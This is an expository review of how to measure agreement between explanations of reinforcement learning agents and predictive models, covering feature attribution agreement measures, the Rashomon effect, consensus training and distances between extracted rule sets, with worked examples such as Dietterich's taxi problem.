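# Measuring whether two explanations of an agent differ, and whether agents trained alike share one

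## What it means to compare two explanations of an agent

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how to describe, in terms a person can follow, why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. Its reinforcement learning branch deals with agents, which are programs that learn a task by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting what they do. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers from this branch and found no consensus on how to classify the methods. So a researcher can easily end up with two explanations of one agent, or with one explanation each for two agents trained the same way. Determining whether the two explanations differ requires a numerical measure. It also requires care about what each one explains, because two explanations can differ without disagreeing.

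### A taxi with a fuel tank

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a small problem that researchers still use to try out explanations. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: the taxi's square, the passenger's location (a marked square or the taxi itself) and the destination. There are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. In each state the taxi takes one of six *actions*: a move north, south, east or west, a pick-up or a put-down. After each action it receives a numerical *reward*. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery and −10 for a pick-up or put-down in the wrong place.

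Dietterich also described a version with fuel. Moving one square uses one unit, and the taxi has an additional action, refueling at a filling station. If it runs out of fuel before the delivery, it loses 20 and the trip ends. The state must now include the fuel level, because the best action in a given square can be different with a full tank than with a nearly empty one.

A *policy* is the function an agent uses to choose an action in each state. The goal of training is a policy with a high *return*, the total reward over a trip. A table of actions is enough for 500 states, but for larger problems the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, and the *random seed* is the number that determines those values and the other random parts of a run, such as the order of the training data. Two policies are *trained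 alike* if they share the task, the data or environment, the architecture and the settings, and their training differs only in the seed.

### Four explanations of the same taxi

Suppose the taxi is driving south to fetch a passenger. One kind of explanation, a *feature attribution*, scores each input feature by its influence on an output. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) computed scores called Shapley values for an optimal policy in the version without fuel. A feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in the output when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. The passenger's location had the largest score, the taxi's two coordinates had scores similar to each other, and the destination had a small negative score.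 In *Why? Why not? When?*, Mishra, Soni, Huang and colleagues (2021) used their own visual tool to answer the same sort of question ("why south?"), and the answer also pointed to the positions of the taxi and the passenger.

A second kind of explanation is a set of rules. For the taxi with fuel, the rules might be to drive to the filling station if the tank holds too little for the trip, and otherwise to drive to the passenger if the passenger is not on board. Researchers usually obtain rules by recording what the policy does and fitting a simpler model, a *surrogate*, to the record. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022) did this with states and actions from 500 test environments, producing rules that join conditions with "and" and "or". *ORCAID* (2026) extends this to agents with continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle. Each of its rules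 pairs a condition on the state with a linear formula for the action.

Someone who watches the taxi without knowing its rewards could also work backwards from its behavior to an *inferred reward function*, with a small penalty for each move, a large reward for a delivery, and a large penalty for an empty tank. This explains the policy by the purpose it seems to serve.

The fourth kind describes the *internal mechanism*. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured which neurons rise and fall together in a network trained on a taxi task with fuel. They then ranked the neurons by how strongly each is tied to other influential ones. The top neuron was in the first hidden layer when the taxi had one job to finish and in the third when it had two. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement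 Learning* (2025) reads a box-pushing agent's plan from the network's internal activity and also steers the agent by altering that activity.

An explanation of an agent can be a ranking, a rule, a reward function or a group of neurons. These have no common form, so existing measures mostly compare explanations of the same type.

### When two explanations answer different questions

To be comparable, two explanations must be about the same thing as well as share a form. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that a feature attribution can be about: the agent's *behaviour* (which action it takes), the *outcome* (the return that follows from that behaviour) and a *prediction* (an estimate of that return).

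Their example is a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign points right and gives the distance as ten miles. Both roads are equally long, and the return is 8 whichever way the car turns. Assume that the car always turns right if it can read either half of the sign, and turns right with probability 0.5 if it can read neither. Reading the sign then raises the probability of a right turn by 0.5, and the Shapley calculation splits this gain evenly between the direction and the distance, so the direction scores +0.25 for behaviour. It scores 0 for the outcome, since a left turn would have earned the same return. An observer who does not know where the car is would predict a return of 8.5, the average over the two junctions on its route. Reading the sign shows that the car is at the farther junction, which lowers the prediction to 8, and the direction's half of that drop gives it a score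 of −0.25 for the prediction.

So the same feature, in the same state of the same policy, has scores of +0.25, 0 and −0.25, all of them correct. Similarly, in the taxi example, the passenger's location is the main reason for driving south, yet it lowers the predicted return because it shows that the passenger is not yet on board. A study that compared these two scores would report a conflict that does not exist.

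Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish four questions about an agent: why it took this action, what its overall goal is, what its goal is for the next few steps, and what would have to change for it to act differently. They propose a separate test for each.

### Four sources of a difference

When two explanations address the same question in the same form, they can differ because of the explanation method, chance in running that method, the trained model or the behaviour itself.

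The junction shows how the method affects an explanation. If we assume instead that the car uses only the direction and ignores the distance, the behaviour scores change from 0.25 each to 0.5 for the direction and 0 for the distance. The car still acts the same when the whole sign is in view; only the assumption about missing information has changed. Explanations can also differ by chance, because exact Shapley values require every subset of the features, so with many features the software uses a random sample. The trained model matters because two networks can choose the same actions with different weights. Behaviour matters because one taxi may have learned to refuel early and another late, in which case their explanations *ought* to differ.

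A researcher who retrains the taxi and also reruns a sampling method with a new seed cannot tell which change produced the gap. To find out, the researcher can hold three of the sources fixed and vary the fourth. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats "same model, different methods" and "same method, different models" as separate questions for this reason. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tests SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, by varying the model's seed with the explainer's seed fixed, then the reverse. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, and the explainer's seed did on two larger ones. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which used models trained on student data and another explanation method, nearly all the variation came from the model's seed. Neither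 seed can therefore be safely ignored in advance. These results concern classifiers and similar predictive models, not agents, and even for those models *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) says it is unclear how the different sources of randomness in training contribute.

For agents, behaviour is the hardest of the four to compare. The same taxi policy can succeed on one trip and fail on the next because new passengers appear at random, so equal success rates over a sample of trips do not prove equal behaviour. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, avoided this problem by computing every state a policy can reach and the probability of every step between those states. They counted two policies as identical in behaviour only if all the states and probabilities matched.

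A study also cannot vary behaviour alone. In a fixed environment, a policy that acts differently is a different model, so the best available design compares pairs of models that behave alike with pairs that do not. If a surrogate's rules are fitted only to recorded actions, they should be the same for two policies that behave identically, provided the records and the fitting are the same. *ORCAID*, however, also adds noise to the states it has collected and queries the policy in the resulting states. Two taxis could act identically in every state they reach but differently in a state they never reach, and their rules could then differ too.

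### Scores, and what to hold them against

Gross and colleagues took taxi policies trained alike and ranked each policy's ten inputs by how much a small change in the input changes the network's output, combined over all the states in the data. Three of these rankings, from a set of 100 policies, show how the basic measures work. Rank 1 is the most important input.

| Input | Policy 15 | Policy 41 | Policy 1 |
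|---|---|---|---|
| Episode finished | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Taxi, x | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Taxi, y | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Passenger on board | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destination, y | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Jobs done | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Passenger, y | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Destination, x | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Passenger, x | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The *Jaccard index* of two sets is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. The top three inputs of policy 15 and the top three of policy 41 include four distinct inputs, two of which are shared, so their Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5.

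A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. For policies 15 and 41, the squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/990 = 0.93.

Policy 1 has the same top three as policy 15, so their Jaccard index is 1, but their rank correlation is only 0.89. Policy 1 is the closer match to policy 15 by Jaccard index, while policy 41 is closer by rank correlation. The measures disagree because the Jaccard index ignores the order within the top three and everything below third place, whereas Spearman's formula counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top.

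Neither number means much without a baseline. The *chance level* is the average score for two unrelated explanations of the same size and form. Two top-three lists drawn at random from ten inputs have an average Jaccard index of 0.20, so 0.5 is well above chance. For top-eight lists the chance level is 0.67, so a score of 0.7 would be little evidence that the explanations agree.

The *noise floor* is the disagreement that remains when one explains the same unchanged model twice. If two runs on one taxi policy already produce top-three lists with an index of 0.5, then an index of 0.5 between two retrained policies says nothing about retraining. (The rankings above involve no sampling once the states are given, so their noise floor should be zero.)

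Researchers usually compare reward functions with a *pseudometric*, a distance that can be zero between two different objects that count as equivalent. Doubling the taxi's rewards from −1, +20 and −10 to −2, +40 and −20 doesn't change the best policy, so a suitable pseudometric assigns the two reward functions a distance of 0.

*Fidelity* is how well an explanation reproduces or predicts what the model does. A surrogate that picks the same action as the taxi in 495 of 500 states has a fidelity of 0.99. The decision trees in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reached that level, although they imitated randomly generated policies, not trained agents. A surrogate with high average fidelity can still be wrong in the states that matter, because the five it misses could be the ones where the taxi has to refuel.

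### The Rashomon effect

The worry that equally good models might support different explanations is older than the current methods. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named it after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. His first illustration is a linear regression limited to five of thirty variables, which allows roughly 140,000 possible subsets. He gives three possible equations whose errors are within 1 per cent of each other but which use almost entirely different variables. The two most similar equations share only one variable, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.11, close to the 0.10 or so expected by chance.

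In Breiman's second illustration, a small neural network was trained 100 times on the same simple data, with only its random starting weights changed. The runs settled into 32 distinct solutions, which had about equal test error but each gave a different picture of the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that if many different models are equally good, a good fit cannot identify the one that generated the data.

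A *Rashomon set* is a set of models that perform equally well, or behave identically, but differ internally. The looser sense requires only similar performance. If the best model has an error of 10 per cent and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model of the chosen type with an error of 11 per cent or less. But two models with the same error can be wrong on different cases, so part of the difference between their explanations may only reflect different predictions. *Can we Agree?* (2023) therefore looks for models that make similar predictions on the same input but rank the features differently. Gross and colleagues set the strictest condition, identical behaviour throughout the task, so any remaining difference between explanations cannot come from how the agents behave in that task.

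### Agreement is not correctness

Two explanations can agree completely and both be wrong. Suppose a researcher fits rules to two taxi policies but records only trips that began with a full tank. Both sets of rules will leave out fuel, so their Jaccard index may well be 1, but both will fail the first time a taxi goes to refuel. Repeating an error in the analysis can have the same effect. Beechey and colleagues report that their earlier paper on the taxi accidentally swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates. A repetition with the same swap would have matched the original perfectly.

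Checking whether an explanation is correct requires testing it against the agent. Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how often people can predict the agent's next action after seeing the explanation. Gross and Spieker instead intervened on the network. Their analysis ranked the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done as the most important inputs for completing two jobs. Cutting the connections from those inputs lowered the probability of completing two jobs from 1 to 0.25, about what a taxi would achieve by guessing among four destinations. For one job, the top-ranked inputs were fuel, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of jobs done, and cutting their connections lowered the probability to zero. This is good evidence that the network depends on these inputs, but weaker evidence for the ranking as a whole, which would also require showing that cutting the low-ranked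 inputs changes little.

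## Agreement measures for feature attributions

The Jaccard index and the rank correlation of the taxi rankings leave out the sign of each score. Suppose fuel scores +0.4 in one explanation of a taxi's move and −0.4 in another. The two rankings can be identical, even though fuel counts for the move in one explanation and against it in the other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) defined six measures that treat membership, order and sign separately. They also coined the term *disagreement problem* for conflicts between the attributions that different methods give for the same prediction. The experiments below all test explanations of predictive models such as classifiers, not agents.

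### What data scientists count as disagreement

The six measures came from interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The top features, usually the first five to ten, were what 21 of them relied on most. Nineteen saw a disagreement when a feature had opposite signs in the two explanations, and 18 when the top features were in a different order. Sixteen looked at the order of particular pairs, such as whether salary outranks credit score in a loan decision.

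The sizes of the scores hardly mattered, since all but one of the 25 said that sizes from different methods are not comparable. LIME, for example, reports the coefficients of a small linear model fitted around one input, while SHAP reports estimated Shapley values. So none of the six measures uses the sizes directly. Researchers who do want to use them often take the *cosine similarity*, which treats each explanation as a vector and is the cosine of the angle between the two. *DeepFaith* (2025) uses it to find near-duplicates among explanations of the same input.

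### One pair of explanations, seven numbers

Take a model with five features and two explanations of one prediction:

- A = (0.50, −0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01)
- B = (0.30, 0.45, −0.25, 0.04, 0.02)

Here k = 3, so the "top" features are the three with the largest absolute scores. The chance levels in the table assume every ordering is equally likely and each sign is independently positive or negative with probability 1/2.

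| Measure | Definition | A and B | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists at the same rank, divided by k | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign, divided by k | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same rank and sign, divided by k | 0 | 0.1 |
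| Rank correlation | Spearman's formula, over a chosen set of features | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of chosen features in the same order, divided by the number of pairs | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity | Σab / (√Σa² × √Σb²) | −0.09 | 0 |

By absolute score, the order of the features is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in A and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 in B. Both top-three lists contain features 1, 2 and 3, so feature agreement is perfect. Only feature 3 has the same rank in both lists, and only feature 1 has the same sign. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.

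The two rankings differ only in the order of features 1 and 2. The squared rank differences therefore add up to 2, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. One of the ten pairs is reversed, so pairwise rank agreement is also 0.9. For the cosine, the products of the scores are 0.150, −0.135, −0.050, 0.002 and 0.0002. The positive product for feature 1 almost cancels the negative products for features 2 and 3, whose scores have opposite signs in the two explanations. The products sum to −0.033, and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths (0.619 and 0.597) gives a cosine of about −0.09.

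Whether A and B agree therefore depends on what someone uses them for. An engineer who needs a list of inputs to check would get the same list from either, but a loan applicant who wants to know whether feature 2 helped or hurt would get opposite answers. The rank correlation of 0.9 also depends heavily on the two features that barely matter. Over the three features with large scores, it is only 0.5. If the software ranks the signed scores instead of the absolute ones, the correlation over all five features is −0.3.

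Feature agreement F contains the same information as the Jaccard index, which equals F/(2 − F). Taxi policies 15 and 41 have a Jaccard index of 1/2, so their feature agreement is 2/3.

### What the measures showed when methods differed

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, alter the input and record how the output changes. The other four use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. Plain Gradient reports the gradient itself, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path to the input from a *baseline*, a reference input such as all zeros, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

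One of the datasets was COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement and signed rank agreement had the lowest scores, mostly under 0.1. The results on images depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

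On COMPAS, Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. This held for every measure, every k and every model. Such a consistent split suggests that the two pairs compute different things, and that the disagreement isn't mainly random error.

The researchers also asked 25 people how they handle such conflicts. Fourteen had run into these conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested checking fidelity. The paper's often-repeated figure, that 86 per cent of respondents used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, refers to twelve of these fourteen people.

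### Chance levels and the choice of k

With d features, each of the top k features in one explanation has probability k/d of appearing in a random top-k list. The chance level of feature agreement is therefore k/d, which is 3/5 = 0.6 in the example. One in ten random pairs of lists would match completely, so the perfect score for A and B is weak evidence of agreement.

For COMPAS, which has seven features, Krishna and colleagues used k = 5. Chance alone then gives a feature agreement of 0.71, and the minimum is 0.6 because two lists of five features must share at least three. The chance level for rank agreement is only 1/7, or about 0.14. The study found that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures, but at least part of that gap comes from differences in chance level. The same caution applies to its finding that rank agreement was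 lower on German Credit, which has 20 features and therefore a chance level of 0.05.

A simple correction is to compute (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On COMPAS with k = 5, a feature agreement of 0.8 becomes 0.3.

The choice of k alone can also decide the result. For A and B, feature agreement is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. At k = d, it is 1 for any two explanations. Rank agreement has no fixed trend as k grows. It fell for the COMPAS network, but for A and B it rises from 0 at k = 1 to 0.6 at k = 5. Because of this dependence on k, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) includes *average overlap*, the mean of the feature agreement at every depth up to k. For A and B at k = 3, it is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Average overlap still depends on k, but one swap at the edge of the list can no longer move it from 0 to 1.

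### Near-ties and correlated features

Suppose three features have the scores 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 in one explanation and 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 in another. The cosine similarity is 0.999 because the scores have barely changed, but the rank correlation is −1 because their order is reversed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found a similar contrast when it compared repeated explanations of the same credit predictions. About 0 per cent of pairs exceeded a random baseline for Euclidean distance, but for one neural model, 49 per cent exceeded the corresponding baseline for changes in the top three features. The paper suggests that this is probably because many scores lie close together.

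A rank measure should be reported with the gaps between the scores, because the order of two features is uninformative if the gap between them is smaller than the noise floor. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tests how reliable the ranking from a set of scores is, using an explainer that outputs random scores as the baseline. SHAP's rankings were generally more reliable than LIME's. On one dataset, the rankings from a third method, DiCE, were nearly as unreliable as the random explainer's.

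Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the taxi's inputs include both the fuel level and the distance driven since the last refuelling, and either can be worked out from the other. If one explanation credits fuel and the other credits distance, feature agreement counts a mismatch, even though both features reflect the same fact about the taxi.

One remedy is to count features from the same correlated group as a match, which can reverse a comparison between methods. *MCIR* (2026) computed Jaccard indices for the top 30 features under repeated subsampling of the data. At the 20 per cent setting, when only identical features counted as matches, its own method scored 0.585 and SHAP scored 0.644. When features from the same group also counted, its method scored 0.641, the highest of all the methods. But the paper defined the groups by a correlation threshold, and a model may use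 two correlated features differently.

The correct attribution can also be unclear. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) simulated 50 features in ten correlated groups and defined true importance as shared equally among the members of each group. The paper concedes that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an attribution that credits only that one is legitimate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

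### Methods that answer different questions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, give an example in which the target includes the sum of two features, X₁ + X₂, whose averages are 0 and 2. If a network has learned the sum perfectly and the input has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, Gradient gives each feature a score of 1, because the output rises one for one with either. Gradient × Input gives scores of 1 and 2, the amounts the features add to the total. Integrated Gradients with the averages as its baseline gives 1 and 0, since X₂ is exactly at its average. Gradient therefore ties the features, Gradient × Input ranks X₂ first, and Integrated Gradients ranks X₁ first, though none of the three is in error.

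The handling of missing features can also reverse a ranking. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and X₄ varies around the value of X₃. Suppose the input has X₃ = X₄ = 1, and each feature's score is the change in expected output when only that feature is known. If the method fills in the missing features without regard to the known one, X₃ scores 1 and X₄ scores 2. If it accounts for the correlation, X₃ scores 3, because knowing X₃ also raises the expected value of X₄. X₄ then scores about 2.76, which puts it below X₃.

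The product 3X₁X₂ causes another kind of conflict. Averaged over X₂, the effect of X₁ is zero, because X₂ is also −1 or 1 with equal probability and the two cases cancel. When X₂ is known, the effect of X₁ is 3X₁X₂. Herbinger and colleagues therefore split the data into regions where the methods agree. For example, when X₂ = 1, both calculations give X₁ an effect of 3X₁.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, drew up a taxonomy that traces such conflicts to five choices, which researchers often leave unstated:

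- the *value function*, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the *reference*, or baseline;
- the *path* from the baseline to the input, for methods that average gradients;
- the *perturbation distribution*, which determines the altered inputs that the method tries;
- the *conservation rule*, which governs how some methods pass scores back through the layers of a network.

They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Their protocol for checking a disagreement has four steps:

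1. Verify that both methods explain the same output number and use the same units, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare the value functions and the baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

The protocol is strict, and it is a proposal from a literature review, not an experimental result. Plain Gradient has no baseline, so its conflict with KernelSHAP could never pass the second step. This fits the COMPAS results, where Gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, conflicted with two methods that measure contributions. Using a single method is not enough to pass either. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, explained a flood-detection network by covering parts of radar images. Changing the size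 and shape of the covered patches, or what replaced them, produced ambiguous and even contradictory maps.

Comparing two models trained alike is easier in this respect, because the researcher can use the same method for both. With agents, however, behavior can change the baseline the method uses. SHAP fills in missing features from background examples, which serve as a baseline. If each taxi's examples come from its own trips, two policies that drive differently will have different baselines, and this will account for part of the gap between their explanations.

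### Simulations with a known answer

With real data nobody knows the correct attribution, so the measures can only show that two methods differ. Koenen and Wright simulated data in which the target is a sum of separate feature effects plus noise, so each feature's true contribution to each case is known. They trained networks on the data and, for each feature, correlated the attributions with the true contributions over 1,000 test cases. They repeated this 200 times with 12 features.

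With standardised inputs, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based methods followed the true contributions closely. The correlations for Gradient and SmoothGrad scattered around zero for continuous features and were often strongly negative for binary ones. A second simulation tested whether the methods could pick out the relevant features among 20, half of which were irrelevant. The plain gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects, whereas Integrated Gradients, with the average input as its baseline, had marked weaknesses. A method that measures contributions poorly can therefore still be very good at identifying relevant features.

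Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. A baseline can add a constant to all of a feature's scores, which doesn't affect their correlation but can change how features rank within a single case. Two methods can therefore both correlate well with the ground truth across cases and still rank the features differently in each one. The conclusion is convincing for their simulated data, but those data had no correlated features and no interactions, the two sources of disagreement in the *GRANITE* example. It is still unclear how much of the disagreement on real data comes from baselines. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), another benchmark with synthetic data, found no attribution method that was best under all conditions.

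### Training a model so that its explanations agree

A developer who can't decide between conflicting explanations could instead change the model until they stop conflicting. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this by adding a reward for agreement to the training objective. The quantity to minimise is

L = (1 − λ) × task loss − λ × [μs + (1 − μ)p],

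where s is the Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same input and p is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of their scores. The weight λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ divides the agreement term between ranks and scores. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second λ, but minimising that expression would push the correlations down.) Both correlations are there because either can be high while the other is low. In one of the paper's examples, the scores have the same sizes but different signs, so s is 1 and p is −0.83.

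The two explanations in the objective were Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Because training needs smooth functions, the objective used a soft approximation of the ranks instead of the exact ranks. On California Housing, one of three datasets, training with λ = 0.5 raised the pairwise rank agreement of this pair from 87 to 96 per cent on unseen data. Agreement also rose between methods that were not in the objective, such as SmoothGrad and LIME (from 56 to 79 per cent). On a dataset of electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

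The training that raised agreement also made the networks more nearly linear. This is the strongest reason to think the explanations became more faithful, meaning that they better reflect what the model does, because LIME approximates a model with a linear one and should fit a more linear network better. But Schwarzschild and colleagues also made networks more linear with a standard penalty on large weights, and agreement barely improved. Agreement is therefore not a reliable sign of any effect linearity has on faithfulness.

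Their only direct check on the quality of the explanations was to add random "junk" features with no predictive value and count how often one reached the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8 per cent of cases after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, it fell from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent. These results make it unlikely that the explanations had become meaningless, but they don't show that the real features are in the right order or have the right signs. The researchers say they had no ground truth.

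A closely related experiment did measure faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier with an added objective for its explanations, and the highlighted areas matched the tumours better. One test inserts the parts of an image in order of importance and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. That score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. The reverse test deletes the important parts first, and its score, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test gave 0.57 for both models. The result shows that explanations can improve on one desirable property without a general gain in faithfulness, although the objective here was not agreement between methods.

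Explanations can also disagree while being similarly faithful in models without any such training. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), several kinds of explanation for ChatGPT's outputs had similar faithfulness scores but disagreed strongly with one another. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that one explanation is much better than the other, although the paper notes that all of them may have been mediocre.

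The higher agreement from consensus training is therefore not evidence of greater faithfulness. Faithfulness is hard to test directly, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the concept leaves choices open, so reasonable tests can give different verdicts. Sarpong and Commey describe a more decisive check for text classifiers, which is to plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the explanations rank it near the top. Running this check on networks trained with and without the agreement term would show whether the explanations that agree after consensus training also identify the features the model relies on.

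## Distances between sets of rules that describe a policy

A set of rules describes a whole policy, unlike a feature attribution, which usually explains one decision. A researcher can compare two rule sets by their wording or by the actions they prescribe in the same states.

In the technical note *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (August 1994), Turney argued for comparing rules by what they imply. Engineers at a manufacturing plant had lost confidence in decision trees that predicted accurately, because each new batch of data produced a radically different tree. Turney objected that measures based on the wording of rules are ad hoc, cannot be used to compare models of different kinds, and count logically equivalent rules as different.

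Veronese (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, noted the same problem with agents, a lack of principled methods for judging how faithfully rules approximate a neural policy. In July 2026 Veronese's group at the University of Verona published four metrics for rules extracted from agents. Activation rate and feature coverage describe a single rule set, while syntactic and semantic distance compare two.

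### From recorded actions to rules

The Verona researchers extract rules by *inductive logic programming*, which searches for a short logic program that accounts for a set of examples. They first choose a vocabulary, which for a warehouse robot covers what the robot is carrying and the direction and distance of any requested shelf, delivery point or other robot in view.

Each recorded step then becomes an example with three parts: the facts that hold in the state, the action the agent took, and the actions it could have taken but did not. The rules, applied to these facts, should derive the action taken and none of the others.

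*The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes the software that does the search. The user specifies which terms a rule may contain and how they may combine, which yields a finite list of possible rules. ILASP searches for the shortest set of these rules that fits every example. If some examples may be wrong, each can carry a penalty, and ILASP then minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties for the examples they don't fit.

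The researchers list ten rules for one warehouse robot. Under one rule, the robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Under another, it turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east.

### Syntactic and semantic distance

A rule consists of an action and a *body*, which is the list of conditions for that action. The rule *fires* in a state if all the conditions hold there. Let B₁ and B₂ be the bodies that two rule sets contain for the same action. Then

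syntactic distance = 1 − |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|,

which is one minus the Jaccard index. For a whole policy, the researchers average this over the actions. For the semantic distance, let D₁ and D₂ be what the two rule sets derive in the same state. Then

semantic distance = the average over states of 1 − |D₁ ∩ D₂| / |D₁ ∪ D₂|.

Suppose one car's only rule is to slow down if a vehicle is within 10 metres, and another's is to slow down if a vehicle is within 11. The rules' bodies differ, so the syntactic distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the second rule depended on something unrelated, such as which lane the vehicle is in.

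For the semantic distance, take twenty states in which the vehicle is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 metres away. Both rules fire from 1 to 10 metres, so the distance in those states is 0. At 11 metres only one rule fires, and the distance is 1. From 12 to 20 metres neither rule fires. Both sets of derived actions are then empty, and the Jaccard index is 0/0. The result depends on how the researcher treats these nine states:

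| Treatment of states where neither rule fires | Calculation | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as agreement | 1/20 | 0.05 |
| Drop them | 1/11 | 0.09 |
| Count them as disagreement | 10/20 | 0.5 |

Counting two empty sets as a disagreement makes little sense, because it gives the 10-metre rule a distance of 0.5 from itself. Software will do this if it returns an index of 0 for two empty sets. The published definition includes no convention for this case.

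It also leaves open whether the sets include the facts about the state. ILASP works with *answer sets*, which normally contain these facts as well as the derived actions. If the comparison includes the facts, the sets are never both empty, but the shared facts reduce every distance. For the same two braking rules, the distance would be 0.025 with one fact per state and 0.005 with nine.

The results suggest that the researchers compared only the actions. One of their games has four actions, and at least four facts describe each state. If the distance also counted the facts, it could not exceed 0.5 in that game, yet the paper describes the distance between opposing players as very high. This does not show how the researchers treated states where neither rule set derives anything.

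How a study treats states where neither rule fires can decide whether two agents appear to converge. Two agents might have unrelated rules for the same action, each firing in 30 per cent of states early in training and 10 per cent later. The average distance between the rules falls from 0.42 to 0.18 if states where neither fires count as agreement, but rises from 0.82 to 0.95 if the researcher drops those states. The problem is greatest when a study reports a separate distance for each action, because any one action is taken in only a minority of states.

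### The choice of states

The semantic distance also depends on which states go into the average. If states where neither braking rule fires count as agreement, the distance between the rules drops from 0.05 to 0.01 when the vehicle can be up to 100 metres away instead of 20.

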